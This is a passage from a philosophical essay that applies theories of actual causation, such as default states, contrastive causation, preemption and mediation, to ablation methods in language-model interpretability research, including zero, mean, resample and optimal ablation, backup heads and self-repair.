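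We could require a model to represent all and only the serious possibilities, which would exclude the wormhole and include the prince doing both things. But deciding what is serious may bring back the problems with norms, as it did with the gardener and the queen. McDonald thinks that if we decide without appealing to norms, we will lose some verdicts we wanted to keep.

She therefore prefers "Causal Relativism", on which one thing causes another only relative to a modal profile. Eating the biscuits caused the plant to wilt given the lock and the layout of the palace, but not given everything that was physically possible. This preserves realism, because what caused what isn't up to us once we have chosen a profile. Norms and practical interests affect only which profile we choose. We usually prefer causal relations that hold across everyday situations, because we can rely on them without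 checking details such as whether a greenhouse is locked.

The comparison with velocity mostly works, but converting claims between profiles is easier in one direction. Let E = 1 if the prince eats biscuits, W = 1 if he waters the plant, and P = 1 if the plant wilts, so that P = 1 − W. If we learn that he must do exactly one of the two, we can replace W with 1 − E and get P = E. But someone who knows only that P = E can't tell whether the plant needed him to water it or to leave the biscuits alone. A wider profile is therefore more informative, although the gas cylinder example suggests that no single model can represent the widest one. Relativity to a profile causes problems when people leave the profile unstated, because two people might then argue about whether eating the biscuits made the plant wilt while agreeing on all the facts about the palace.

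### Causes with stated alternatives

A contrastive theory of causation includes the alternatives in the causal claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes three versions. One adds an alternative to the effect, so that c causes e rather than e*. Another adds an alternative to the cause, so that c rather than c* causes e. Schaffer adds both, which makes causation a relation among four things.

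On Schaffer's view, the prince's eating biscuits rather than watering the plant caused it to wilt rather than thrive, but his eating biscuits rather than taking a nap did not. Both claims are true, and we can understand them without knowing about the lock.

Stating contrasts also prevents some bad inferences. In an example Gallow uses, a dog bites Michael's right hand, so he hails a taxi with his left, and the taxi stops. The bite explains why he used his left hand rather than his right. The taxi stopped because he hailed it with his left hand rather than not hailing it at all. Since the contrasts don't match, we can't conclude that the bite caused the taxi to stop.

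McDonald suggests her relativism may be a demanding form of contrastivism. A modal profile determines what a contrast such as "not red" covers. In the factory yard, "not red" means cyan, but if any physically possible colour is allowed, it means every colour except red. A profile also specifies how the surroundings could have been different, which contrasts for the cause and effect alone do not specify.

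Schaffer's kind of relativity is the closest to that of velocity, because the claim specifies what it is relative to. A researcher reporting an ablation can likewise state the replacement value. But contrasts don't solve the isomorphism problem. Each variable in the models of the rock throwers and the king's coffee has only two values, so each allows only one contrast. The two models still match when we say "Billy throwing rather than not throwing" and "antidote rather than no antidote". Blanchard and Schaffer therefore need their neutralisation variable even if every causal claim includes its contrasts.

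## Replacement values as default states in ablation

Suppose a researcher overwrites one component of a language model with zero, and the probability of the correct next word falls from 0.8 to 0.3. The researcher can report that setting the component to 0 lowers the probability by 0.5. This claim includes an alternative, as Schaffer's contrastive claims do, and anyone with the same network and input can check it. The researcher might instead say that the component is responsible for the correct answer, without giving an alternative. Another researcher who overwrites the component with its average value, and sees the probability fall only to 0.75, may disagree, even though both measurements can be right.

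### Effect claims and responsibility claims

We can call the first kind of claim an effect claim and the second a responsibility claim. An effect claim has the form "setting this component to b changes the output by d". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) includes the replacement value in its notation for the changed output, where y with the subscript v ← v′ is what the network would have produced from the same input if component v had taken the value v′. Once we state b, the network determines d. The claim still holds if we relabel the component's values, because b gets a new label too.

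Claims that a component is responsible for a behaviour usually don't specify the replacement value. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component as necessary for a behaviour if removing the component makes the behaviour disappear, and recommends ablation as the test. According to *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), researchers often zero an attention head, which carries information from earlier words to later ones, and take a drop in performance as evidence that the head is causally responsible.

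Oskin (2026) points out in *Through the Looking Glass* that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has no null value for a component's output. Anyone making a responsibility claim therefore has to justify choosing one replacement value over another, just as Hall and Gallow have to justify calling one state the default. The isomorphism problem carries over only to responsibility claims.

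### Two toy networks

We can model the rock throwers and the king's coffee as small networks. Each uses a ReLU unit, a common artificial neuron that outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise.

- Rock throwers: H = ReLU(1 − X − Y) and Z = 1 − H. X and Y are 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, and Z is 1 if the window shatters.
- King's coffee: H = ReLU(P − A) and S = 1 − H. P is 1 if the coffee contains poison, A is 1 if it contains antidote, and S is 1 if the king survives.

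In the first network, H is 1 only if neither child throws. In the second, it is 1 only if there is poison and no antidote. If we substitute 1 − X for P and Y for A, the second network becomes the first, so the two are isomorphic. Both children actually throw, and the coffee contains antidote but no poison.

| Inputs overwritten with 0 | Window (Z) | King (S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| X, or P | 1 | 1 |
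| Y, or A | 1 | 1 |
| both | 0 | 1 |

Zeroing both inputs changes the output by 1 in the first network and by 0 in the second. This fits the usual judgments, but the difference comes from our choice to let 0 mean "no throw" in one network and "no poison" in the other, not from the equations. If we had used a variable that is 1 when the coffee is free of poison, zeroing both inputs would have poisoned the coffee and removed the antidote, changing the output by 1.

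Zero ablation treats 0 as the default, and it matches Hall's verdicts on the two stories because 0 happens to label the inert state of every input.

### The recoding test

We can test whether a measured effect depends on labels by rewriting the component in other units, adjusting whatever uses it so that the network behaves exactly as before, and ablating again.

Suppose a component h is 1 on 90% of inputs, including the current one, and 0 on the rest, and the output is y = h. The component can also be written as g = 1 − h, so that y = 1 − g and g is 0 on the current input. The table shows how far each replacement moves the output from its current value of 1.

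| Replacement | Effect using h | Effect using g |
|---|---|---|
| zero | 1 | 0 |
| mean over inputs | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| value from a random input, averaged over draws | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| constant that minimises squared error | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Zero ablation fails the test. The two networks give the same output for every input, but by this measure the component accounts for the whole output under one coding and does nothing under the other. Mean ablation passes because the mean is 0.9 for h and 0.1 for g, and both lead to an output of 0.9.

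More generally, let g = r(h), where r is any one-to-one recoding, and let the later components undo r before using the value. Setting g to b then has the same effect as setting h to r⁻¹(b).

- Zero: r⁻¹(0) is 0 only if r leaves 0 where it was. Zero ablation therefore survives a change of scale but not a shift.
- Mean: if r(h) = mh + k, the mean of g is m times the mean of h, plus k, which decodes to the mean of h. The mean survives a change of scale and a shift, but not nonlinear recoding in general.
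- Resampling: a value r(h′) from another input decodes to h′, whatever r is.
- Loss-minimising constant: a search over values of g covers the same possible outputs as a search over values of h, so the lowest average loss is the same.

The effect of replacing a value with its mean can depend on how the value is encoded. Suppose h is 1 or 3 equally often, y = h, and h is now 3. Replacing h with its mean, 2, lowers y by 1. If we store the square of h instead, the mean of 1 and 9 is 5, which decodes to about 2.24, so y falls by about 0.76. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) repeats an example from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda in which two neurons' joint activity always lies on a circle. Their mean is the centre of the circle, a state the pair never reaches. If we recorded the same activity as an angle from 0 to 360 degrees, the mean would be 180 degrees, which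 is on the circle.

### Is zero ever a real default?

Zero could still be the right replacement value if there were an independent reason to treat it as an inert state. In a transformer, each component adds its output to a running total that later components take as input. A component that outputs 0 therefore adds nothing, and so seems similar to Hall's dormant neuron.

A component may add roughly the same amount on every input, and later components may have learned to work with that amount. We could move this constant from the component's output into a bias, a fixed number that many networks add anyway. The running total would be unchanged on every input, but zeroing the component would now remove less. What counts as "adding nothing" therefore depends partly on how the network divides its constants among its parts.

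*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes the same division, splitting a head's output into a reference mean and a deviation from that mean on the current input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Neither is obviously the correct way to remove a head. The mean seems irrelevant to what a head contributes by responding to a particular input, but it matters to whether the network could run without the head at all.

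Mueller reports that researchers generally consider zero ablation unprincipled unless the units' default value is 0. His example is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a long list of features, most of which are 0 on any given input. Zero is easier to justify as a default there because it means the feature is absent. But a feature's absence can matter as much as its presence. For example, a feature for "no poison" would be 0 when the coffee was poisoned.

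This seems to be the closest that ablation research comes to the philosophical debate. Mueller uses the two rock throwers to warn that single ablations miss redundant causes, and he mentions default values when explaining Halpern's conditions under which dependence carries along a chain. But he does not discuss isomorphic models, and none of the experiments below connects its choice of baseline to Hall's argument or to Blanchard and Schaffer's reply. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses the theory differently, applying Halpern's 2015 definition to network predictions.

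### Could we do without a baseline?

The Halpern–Pearl definitions don't single out one replacement value, since any alternative that changes the outcome is enough. In the example with y = h, setting h to 0 would change the outcome, so h = 1 is a cause under either coding.

A component's activity can usually be any number, and a large enough number would disrupt almost any output. If any replacement value were allowed, nearly every component would count as a cause of nearly everything. To avoid this, we have to say which alternatives are too strange to consider. Halpern used his normality ranking for this purpose.

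Taking values from real inputs doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that replacing one number in a network's internal state with its value from another input can create a combination that no input produces, even though each number is normal by itself.

Mueller suggests a more modest way to treat active and inactive states alike. Besides ablating active components, researchers should inject high activity into inactive ones. In the two-value example, this means trying both h = 0 and h = 1, and swapping the labels doesn't change the pair of results. This approach gives us more effect claims, but we still have to decide which of them bear on responsibility.

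### Labels and distributions

Resampling gives the same result under any one-to-one recoding because it copies a state the component takes on another input, whatever we call that state. But the result does depend on which other inputs we choose. In the earlier example, the effect of h was 0.1 because h was 1 on 90% of inputs. If we choose inputs on which h is 1 half the time, the effect becomes 0.5, and if h is 1 on only 10% of them, it becomes 0.9. If h is 1 on all of them, the effect is 0, even though y copies h exactly.

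The king's coffee example shows how much this can matter. The cup still contains antidote and no poison, but we now replace both inputs with independent random draws.

| Court | Share of cups with poison | Share with antidote | Average effect on survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| peaceful | 1% | 50% | 0.005 |
| dangerous | 90% | 10% | 0.81 |

Relabelling cannot change these numbers, yet the same cup has a tiny effect in one court and a large one in the other. Resampling uses what usually happens as the default, so it shares the drawbacks of ranking by frequency. It also tends to give small effects to components in their usual state, much as Halpern and Hitchcock's theory yielded no cause for the broken glass at the fairground. In terms of the earlier senses of objectivity, passing the recoding test provides a kind of invariance but not independence from the researcher's interests.

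Those interests sometimes give a good reason to choose a particular replacement value. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied tiny transformers compiled from programs, so the correct algorithm was known. One transformer computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries useful information only about each character's position, which is the same for every input. Resampling preserves that information, so the connection seems unnecessary, but zeroing removes the information.

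Earlier researchers tested three search algorithms that used resampling, but took the connections needed under zero ablation as the correct answer. The algorithms appeared to miss some of those connections. When Miller and colleagues instead counted the connections needed under resampling as correct, all three algorithms recovered them perfectly. They conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". Zero ablation is a reasonable choice if keeping track of position is part of what we want to explain, and resampling is reasonable if we take position tracking for granted.

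This is a good defence of choosing a baseline to suit the question, but it also narrows the responsibility claim. The connection is responsible for the network working at all, not for which answer it gives. A researcher who says only that the connection "matters" omits this contrast, which determines whether the claim is true.

Even two replacements with the same name can differ in this way. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses two "mean" ablations, one with an average over the prompts under test and the other with an average over separate control prompts without repetition. It treats them as answering different questions.

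A distribution of replacement values can also be too similar to the current input to reveal much. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studied a network that finds formulas to fit data. Resampling all the components should have stopped the network from producing the right operator, but it still did well at producing the sine function. The replacement values evidently still carried information that favoured sine, so a small effect from replacing any one component would have shown little.

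### Noise or another prompt?

Experiments can show how much the choice of replacement value matters in practice. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. They ran a network on a clean prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", ran it again on a corrupted version, and restored some of the clean activity to see whether the answer "Paris" came back. The corrupted run is the baseline. They corrupted the prompt either by adding random noise to the network's representation of "The Eiffel Tower" or by replacing those words with "The Colosseum".

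Researchers tested GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time. (These layers process each word position separately.) With noise, the effect of restoring layers peaked clearly around layer 16, which seemed to show where the model recalls the fact. This peak was two to five times as high as the one with swapped names, which hardly stood out.

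Zhang and Nanda also tested the smaller GPT-2 on 500 sentences in which two people, such as John and Mary, go somewhere and John gives something to Mary. The model has to predict "Mary". They counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured effects by the probability of the right name, swapping names identified three of the four heads known to steer the model away from the repeated name, but neither of the two that detect the repetition. Adding noise identified two of the four steering heads and one of the two detection heads. The choice of corruption therefore changed which heads seemed responsible, as well as how large their effects were.

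Noise also seems to have put the model into an unnatural state. The heads that copy the answer put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name in clean prompts, but with noise they split it almost evenly, with 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping names where possible, because the corrupted prompt is then an input the model could plausibly receive. They don't dismiss the results from noise as illusions. On some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave the sharper peak.

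### The least damaging replacement

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, offer a principled reason for choosing a particular replacement value. They ask how well the model could have performed without the information in a component. Ablation can hurt performance by deleting that information, but also by "spoofing", or inserting misleading information that makes the model process the input as if it were a different one or puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. To minimize spoofing, they replace the component with the constant that gives the lowest average loss.

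They compared this method with others by ablating GPT-2's attention heads and feed-forward layers on the task about John and Mary. For the median component, the table's middle column gives the damage from the optimal constant as a share of the damage from each method. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of components matches the ranking from prompts with different names.

| Replacement | Optimal damage as a share of this method's | Rank correlation with changed-name prompts |
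|---|---|---|
| zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

The optimal constant necessarily does the least damage on average, so the middle column alone doesn't establish that the method is right. But there is good reason to read the gap as spoofing, because a constant carries no information about the input. If one constant does much less harm than another replacement that also carries none, the extra harm can't come from lost information. For the median component, this extra harm made up most of what zero ablation measured.

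This is a better reason than convenience, but it concerns average performance, whereas a responsibility claim may concern a single output. In the earlier example, h equals 1 on 90% of inputs. If we measure loss by absolute error instead of squared error, the best constant is 1. Replacing h with 1 then changes nothing on an input where h is 1, even though the output copies h. The method correctly measures how much the model's average loss would rise across all inputs, but it would be a mistake to conclude that h played no part in this output.

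Li and Janson search for the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. The best possible constant doesn't depend on how we code the component, but the search might stop at a different one if we recoded the component nonlinearly.

### When the baseline makes little difference

Several recent experiments found that the choice of replacement value hardly mattered. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) gave a model examples of addition in which every answer was one too high. The model learned the pattern but went back to ordinary addition when an ablation disabled certain heads. Accuracy on the altered sums fell to 0% and accuracy on ordinary addition rose to 100%, whether the replacement was zero, a mean over 100 standard additions or the value from a matching ordinary prompt.

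In other cases, the replacement value changes the size of an effect but not the conclusion. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) disabled the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance on GSM8K fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means. Zeroing five random heads lowered it by about 6%. On simple arithmetic, disabling the selected heads lowered performance by 60.2% with zeros and 55.4% with means. *Beyond Importance* (2026) tested factual recall in GPT-2 with 500 pairs of prompts, and the first feed-forward layer ranked highest whether the replacements were zeros, means or swapped values.

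In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits, which are small parts of a network that each supposedly perform a task. Across six tasks and five models, they found that zeroing a task's own circuit of heads and layers often did about as much damage as zeroing another task's circuit. With one of their two methods for finding circuits, the average difference was 0.7 percentage points. Their conclusions held when they repeated the experiments with means instead of zeros.

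A responsibility claim is stronger if replacing a component's value with zero, its mean or its value on another input has nearly the same effect, because we then don't have to decide which replacement is the true default. But this agreement covers only the replacements somebody tried. It is weaker evidence if those replacements are all close together, as zero and the mean are for a component whose value is usually near zero.

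### When it makes a large difference

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which looks for backup heads that take over when others fail, compared four replacement values on the task about John and Mary. Ranking GPT-2's heads by ablating them one at a time scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampling, 0.699 with matched random noise and 0.753 with means. A ranking that also accounted for how the heads behave when others are disabled was stable across all four. Some of the apparent dependence on the baseline may therefore come from testing components one at a time, which also causes the trouble with the rock throwers.

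Researchers may also prefer a baseline because it gives clearer results. In early tests for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, and the main experiments used zero ablation. This is uncomfortably close to the practice Nappo criticizes, in which philosophers choose a ranking to fit the verdict they want. *Thinking Sparks!* rightly treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads "under complete removal".

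A difference in statistical significance between replacement values is weaker evidence of a real conflict. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found a result that was significant with resampling but not with zeros or means. When it compared the replacements directly, no difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Zeros had also damaged the circuits so badly that accuracy fell to between 0.33 and 0.51, leaving little to measure.

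Even researchers who agree on zero as the replacement value can get different results if they apply it at different points in the network. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* examined a natural-looking way to zero one head that acts after the network has mixed the outputs of all the heads in a layer. On a copying task in GPT-2, the effects of this method barely correlated with those of a corrected version (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The first method ablates the wrong component, though researchers would describe either one as "zero ablation."

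The baseline matters most when researchers test whether a small set of components is sufficient by keeping that set and replacing everything else. Oskin used the same components for both kinds of test, in a network with GPT-2's basic design.

| Test | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| replace the chosen components: prediction changes | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| keep only the chosen components: prediction survives | 33% | 5% | 3% |

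In the first test, the replacement goes into a small part of the network. In the second, it goes into nearly all of it, so the kept components have to work in a network that is mostly baseline. According to Oskin, zeros are so favourable here because most of what the model writes pushes against the predicted word. Zeroing everything outside the set removes that opposition, which can make the set look sufficient. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) gives a similar warning about a group of heads in a Llama model. The model did well when only those heads were kept and the others were zeroed, but it also lost little when those heads themselves were zeroed.

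Li and Janson found large differences in tests of this kind too. For circuits with 1,000 connections on the task about John and Mary, the lowest loss they could reach with optimal constants was 62% below the lowest with means and 88% below the lowest with resampling. The choice of replacement also affected the apparent quality of an earlier, hand-made circuit. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had 29% less loss than the hand-made one. With the other replacements, even circuits smaller than the hand-made one had 84% to 85% less loss than it did. Li and Janson take this as a sign that the other methods exaggerate the hand-made circuit's faults, which is plausible if that circuit contains the right parts.

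One of Oskin's main results also depends on zeros. On average, eight components were enough to produce the model's prediction when Oskin zeroed every other component at the same word position. Eight random components never produced it in 115 predictions, so zeroing the rest is not enough by itself. But this control tests the choice of components, not the choice of zero as the replacement value. Only repeating the experiment with means or resampled values could show whether the same components would still be enough.

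## Which components to treat as variables in a network

When the three-variable model of the king's coffee gave the wrong answer, Blanchard and Schaffer added a variable for neutralisation instead of asking which states were normal. A researcher with a puzzling ablation result could also try changing the variables. If the test leaves out a component that matters, or groups the network's numbers badly, a better replacement value may not help.

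### Heads that take over

The best-known case comes from the task about John and Mary, in which GPT-2 has to name Mary as the person John gives something to. GPT-2 gives every possible next word a score. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) searched for heads that directly increase the right name's score minus the wrong name's. They found three, which they called name movers because they attend to the right name and copy it to the output.

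Wang and colleagues then ablated all the name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences about three unrelated people. The margin fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, now known as backup name movers, took over the copying. Before the ablation, only four of the eight closely resembled name movers.

This has the same structure as the backup poisoner story. The name movers produce the answer, but the backups would have produced it if the name movers had not, so the simple dependence test shows almost no effect. A different replacement value is unlikely to fix this, because any value that removes the name movers' signal also activates the backups.

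Suppose the name movers contribute P = 2 to the margin and other components contribute 1. The backups contribute B = 1.8 − 0.9P, which is 0 when P = 2. The margin is 1 + P + B = 3. If we set P to 0, B rises to 1.8 and the margin falls only to 2.8. But if we set P to 0 and hold B at its actual value of 0, the margin falls to 1, a drop equal to the name movers' full contribution of 2.

We can hold B fixed only if the model has a variable for it. McDonald's rule about partial mediators requires that variable because B lies on one route from the name movers to the margin and another route bypasses it. Halpern's 2015 definition also lets us hold B at its actual value, and *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* adopts that definition partly because it handles preemption.

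*Conditional Co-Ablation* tried this on GPT-2. Removing the three name movers changed the usual margin of 2.57 by only 0.28. When the researchers also froze the heads their method had identified as backups, holding them at their outputs from the intact run, the margin dropped sharply. The network never enters this frozen state by itself, and Andreas and Günther made a similar complaint about having to imagine that Billy's rock missed anyway. But each frozen head at least keeps its real output for that sentence.

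We have to find a backup before we can freeze it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a fully dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in its activity, in how sensitive the output is to it, and in the effect of ablating it alone. The paper therefore measures the effect of ablating each head twice, once with the name movers in place and once without them, and ranks heads by how much that effect grows. This ranking scored 0.941 at finding the eight known backups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best attribution method that used only the intact network scored 0.665. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage, instead of the name movers, lowered the ranking's score to about 0.40, so the backups seem to respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

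It doesn't follow that the backups helped produce the original answer. In the poisoning story, the backup did nothing and so didn't cause the death. Wang and colleagues still include the eight backup heads in their circuit of 26, because they want a circuit that keeps matching the network when the same parts are removed from both. That aim is reasonable, but the resulting circuit includes both the components that produced the answer and others that only could have.

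### Repair outside one task

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers and found that another layer compensated, even in language models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. This casts doubt on Wang and colleagues' guess that GPT-2 had learned to compensate because its training used dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual attention heads on ordinary text. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, and measured how much later parts of the network made up for the loss of the head's direct contribution to the correct word's score. If a head contributes 0.5 directly but the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They ran this test on a million words or word pieces from the training text of Pythia-1B, a small language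 model, and did similar tests on other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes ablating a helpful head even improved the prediction.

Some of the repair came from a rescaling step rather than from any head or layer. Before computing its scores, the network divides the running total by a measure of the total's size. Removing a head tends to shrink the total, so the division amplifies whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda checked this for one head in Pythia-160M on the words where that head mattered most. The amplification occurred 91% of the time when they replaced the head's output by resampling, 99% when they used its mean, and every time when they used zeros. They roughly estimate that it may account for 30% of self-repair.

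This is good evidence for the Blanchard–Schaffer approach. Researchers often treat the division as a technicality and leave it out when they explain how a network works. To see what a head contributes, we may have to treat the size of the running total as a separate variable and hold it fixed, as Rushing and Nanda suggest.

They also ask whether a head is important or irrelevant if the rest of the network fully compensates when it is ablated. The route test supports calling it important, because the output still depends on the head when we hold the compensating components fixed. The test counts the assassin's poisoning as a cause of death for the same reason.

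### Backups or counterweights?

Repair can also happen without a backup. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, one component raises the right word's score and a later one cancels 70% of the increase. Removing the first component also removes this cancellation, so the score falls by only 30% of what the first had added. *Copy Suppression* (2023) had already found this kind of repair on the task about John and Mary. Two heads that lower the predicted name's score accounted for 39% of the self-repair, while the backup heads worked by a different mechanism.

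In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that such opposition explains much more. They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that were otherwise alike. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on whether the model answered "true" or "false". The researchers moved these neurons step by step from their value on one statement to their value on the other and measured how the contributions of later components changed.

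As the main signal weakened, the later components' contributions changed roughly along straight lines. A backup that activates only when the main signal fails should stay flat at first and then rise. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope. In 52 of these, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, the contribution rose as the main signal weakened. Lines fitted to three settings also predicted the contributions at two intermediate settings fairly well. On the task about John and Mary, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

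They conclude that ablation releases opposition that was already there. The straight lines are good evidence against a sudden switch, but a negative slope doesn't by itself distinguish a counterweight from a backup that responds gradually. We can see this in a second version of the earlier example, where a later head contributes R = −0.9P and the margin is 2.8 + P + R.

| Setting | Name movers (P) | Backup (B) | Counterweight (R) | Margin in either version |
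|---|---|---|---|---|
| intact | 2 | 0 | −1.8 | 3 |
| name movers removed | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 2.8 |
| name movers removed, later head held at its actual value | 0 | 0 | −1.8 | 1 |

The two versions are isomorphic because B is always R + 1.8. B and R have the same slope and differ only in what the later head contributes while the name movers work. To call one head dormant and the other an opponent, we need to know which output counts as contributing nothing.

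Zero is a better candidate for that role here than it was in many ablations. The correct name changes from sentence to sentence, so a fixed bias can't favour it every time, and a head that adds 0 to the margin favours neither name. Ahmad and colleagues also report that all four models had later neurons that worked against the correct answer before any ablation. But we can find out whether the name movers caused the answer without settling whether zero fills that role, because holding the later head fixed lowers the margin by 2 in both versions.

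### Nodes and edges

We can also keep the backups inactive by ablating a connection (an edge) instead of a head (a node). Ablating a node sends the replacement value to every later component, whereas ablating an edge sends it to one chosen component and leaves the others with the original value. In the example, we could replace only what the name movers send to the output. The backups would still receive the name movers' original signal and stay at 0, so the margin would fall to 1. Wang and colleagues used this kind of method to find the name movers.

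However, they tested their finished circuit by ablating nodes, although they had described it as a set of edges. They kept the circuit, replaced the other heads' outputs with averages, and recovered 87% of the full network's margin. Miller and colleagues repeated the test by ablating edges, still treating word positions separately as the circuit does. The median score was well over 100%, so the circuit usually favoured the right name more strongly than the whole network did. Scores fell when they ablated edges at every word position. Scores also varied widely between sentences, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent.

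Miller and colleagues sensibly recommend testing a circuit of edges by ablating edges. But a score over 100% is hardly a success for a circuit meant to reproduce the network's behaviour. It suggests that the circuit leaves out components that reduce the margin, or that the replacement values disturb the components it keeps. If Wang and colleagues had used this test, they might have chosen different edges.

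The result also matters for McDonald's claim that leaving out full mediators is harmless. We can represent an edge by a variable for what one component receives from another. This variable is a full mediator, since the receiving component depends on the sender only through it. A model with these variables added still describes the same network and gives the same outputs, but it allows new interventions, and the circuit's score changes with them. This doesn't refute McDonald, because a circuit score isn't a claim about actual causation, but it does give researchers a reason to include variables that her rule lets them omit.

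### Causes that single ablations miss

Mueller connects backup heads with preemption and says that ablating single components would find the main cause but not its backup. That is true only when the backup doesn't compensate fully. If it does, ablating the main component doesn't change the output either, and we miss both.

True overdetermination, as in the case of the rock throwers, may be less of a problem in practice. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model. Several components often push the output in the same direction, but their effects usually add up, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference. Preemption, by contrast, has been documented in networks.

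Mueller's paper is mainly conceptual, but it includes a case study of how the choice of outcome affects which components we find. Earlier researchers had identified a circuit for how a small model, Pythia-70M, continues numbered lists. The circuit contained a feature for "the next item in a sequence", with nothing leading into it. Mueller ran the same method again, but measured effects on that feature instead of on the predicted word. This revealed features that detect particular numbers. These feed into features for lists of numbers, which feed into features for increasing sequences.

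The first circuit left out these features because it kept only components with a large enough effect on the final prediction. As with the boulder and the hiker, one component can affect a second, and the second can affect the output, even though the first has little overall effect on the output. Mueller recommends keeping some components that matter only locally. The case study covers one feature in one small model, and Mueller labelled the other features by hand, but the general point doesn't depend on those labels.

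### Many explanations that pass

If adding components can correct a mistaken explanation, careful testing might eventually leave only one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests this possibility on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

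| What they searched for | What counted as passing | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| circuits | the part computes XOR perfectly when run alone | 85 |
| interpretations of a circuit | each neuron's activity consistently matches a logic gate | about 536 per circuit |
| places where two chosen algorithms could be located | changing a step in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching neurons | 159 |

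Some of this abundance is harmless. The researchers didn't require a circuit to be minimal, so some of the 85 may differ only in surplus parts. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that we can always get another faithful circuit by adding an idle variable, or by recoding a variable and adjusting the function that uses it. But algorithms for XOR can also differ in substance. One might check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, while another checks for each input whether it is the only 1. Méloux and colleagues found perfect matches for both algorithms in the same network, and they didn't count interpretations that merely swapped the labels 0 and 1.

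Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the effect levelled off after four gates. Large language models have to do far more with their components than these networks, so they may allow fewer rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues reply that someone would have to show this.

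This is awkward for Blanchard and Schaffer, who count one event as a cause of another if it is a cause in at least one apt model. If passing these tests were enough to make a model apt, a neuron could be a cause because it appears in one of 85 circuits, even if it is absent from the other 84. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem, because simplicity didn't single out one explanation in these experiments, and a slightly larger circuit might be the correct description of the network's computation.

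### Does Evident Mediation require the whole network?

McDonald's rule, Evident Mediation, might reduce the number of candidates, because it says which variables a model may not omit. She doesn't apply it to neural networks, and it leads to trouble there. Suppose x is what the input adds to the running total, and a and b are the outputs of two components, one after the other:

- a = f(x)
- b = g(x + a)
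- output = x + a + b

A skip connection carries a past the second component to the output, so the output's equation includes both a and b. Because b also depends on a, it partially mediates a's effect on the output, and a model that includes a must include b.

GPT-2 has 144 heads and 12 feed-forward layers, all connected through the running total in this way. If a causal model has variables for one early head and the output, Evident Mediation also requires variables for every later component that responds to that head, even slightly, which is probably almost all of them. The rule can be satisfied, since a network has finitely many parts, but the 26-head circuit seems to break it.

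When we omit a variable from a causal model, whatever it stood for still operates in the background. Likewise, the heads omitted from a circuit still respond in the intact network, which is the network researchers want to explain. One reply is that these heads don't respond to anything when researchers test the circuit, because the test replaces them with fixed values. Fixed components can't mediate, just as neutralisation can't mediate when the coffee contains no antidote. The circuit may therefore be an apt model of the ablated network, but this doesn't show that it is an apt model of the intact one.

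We could instead use larger units, such as a single variable for the running total at all word positions after a given layer. Everything from earlier layers has to pass through that variable, so a chain of such variables contains only full mediators and satisfies Evident Mediation. Mueller notes that the whole running total is such a bottleneck, but that units this coarse are hard to interpret. Evident Mediation therefore allows a chain that explains very little or a model of nearly the whole network, but excludes most of the circuits in between.

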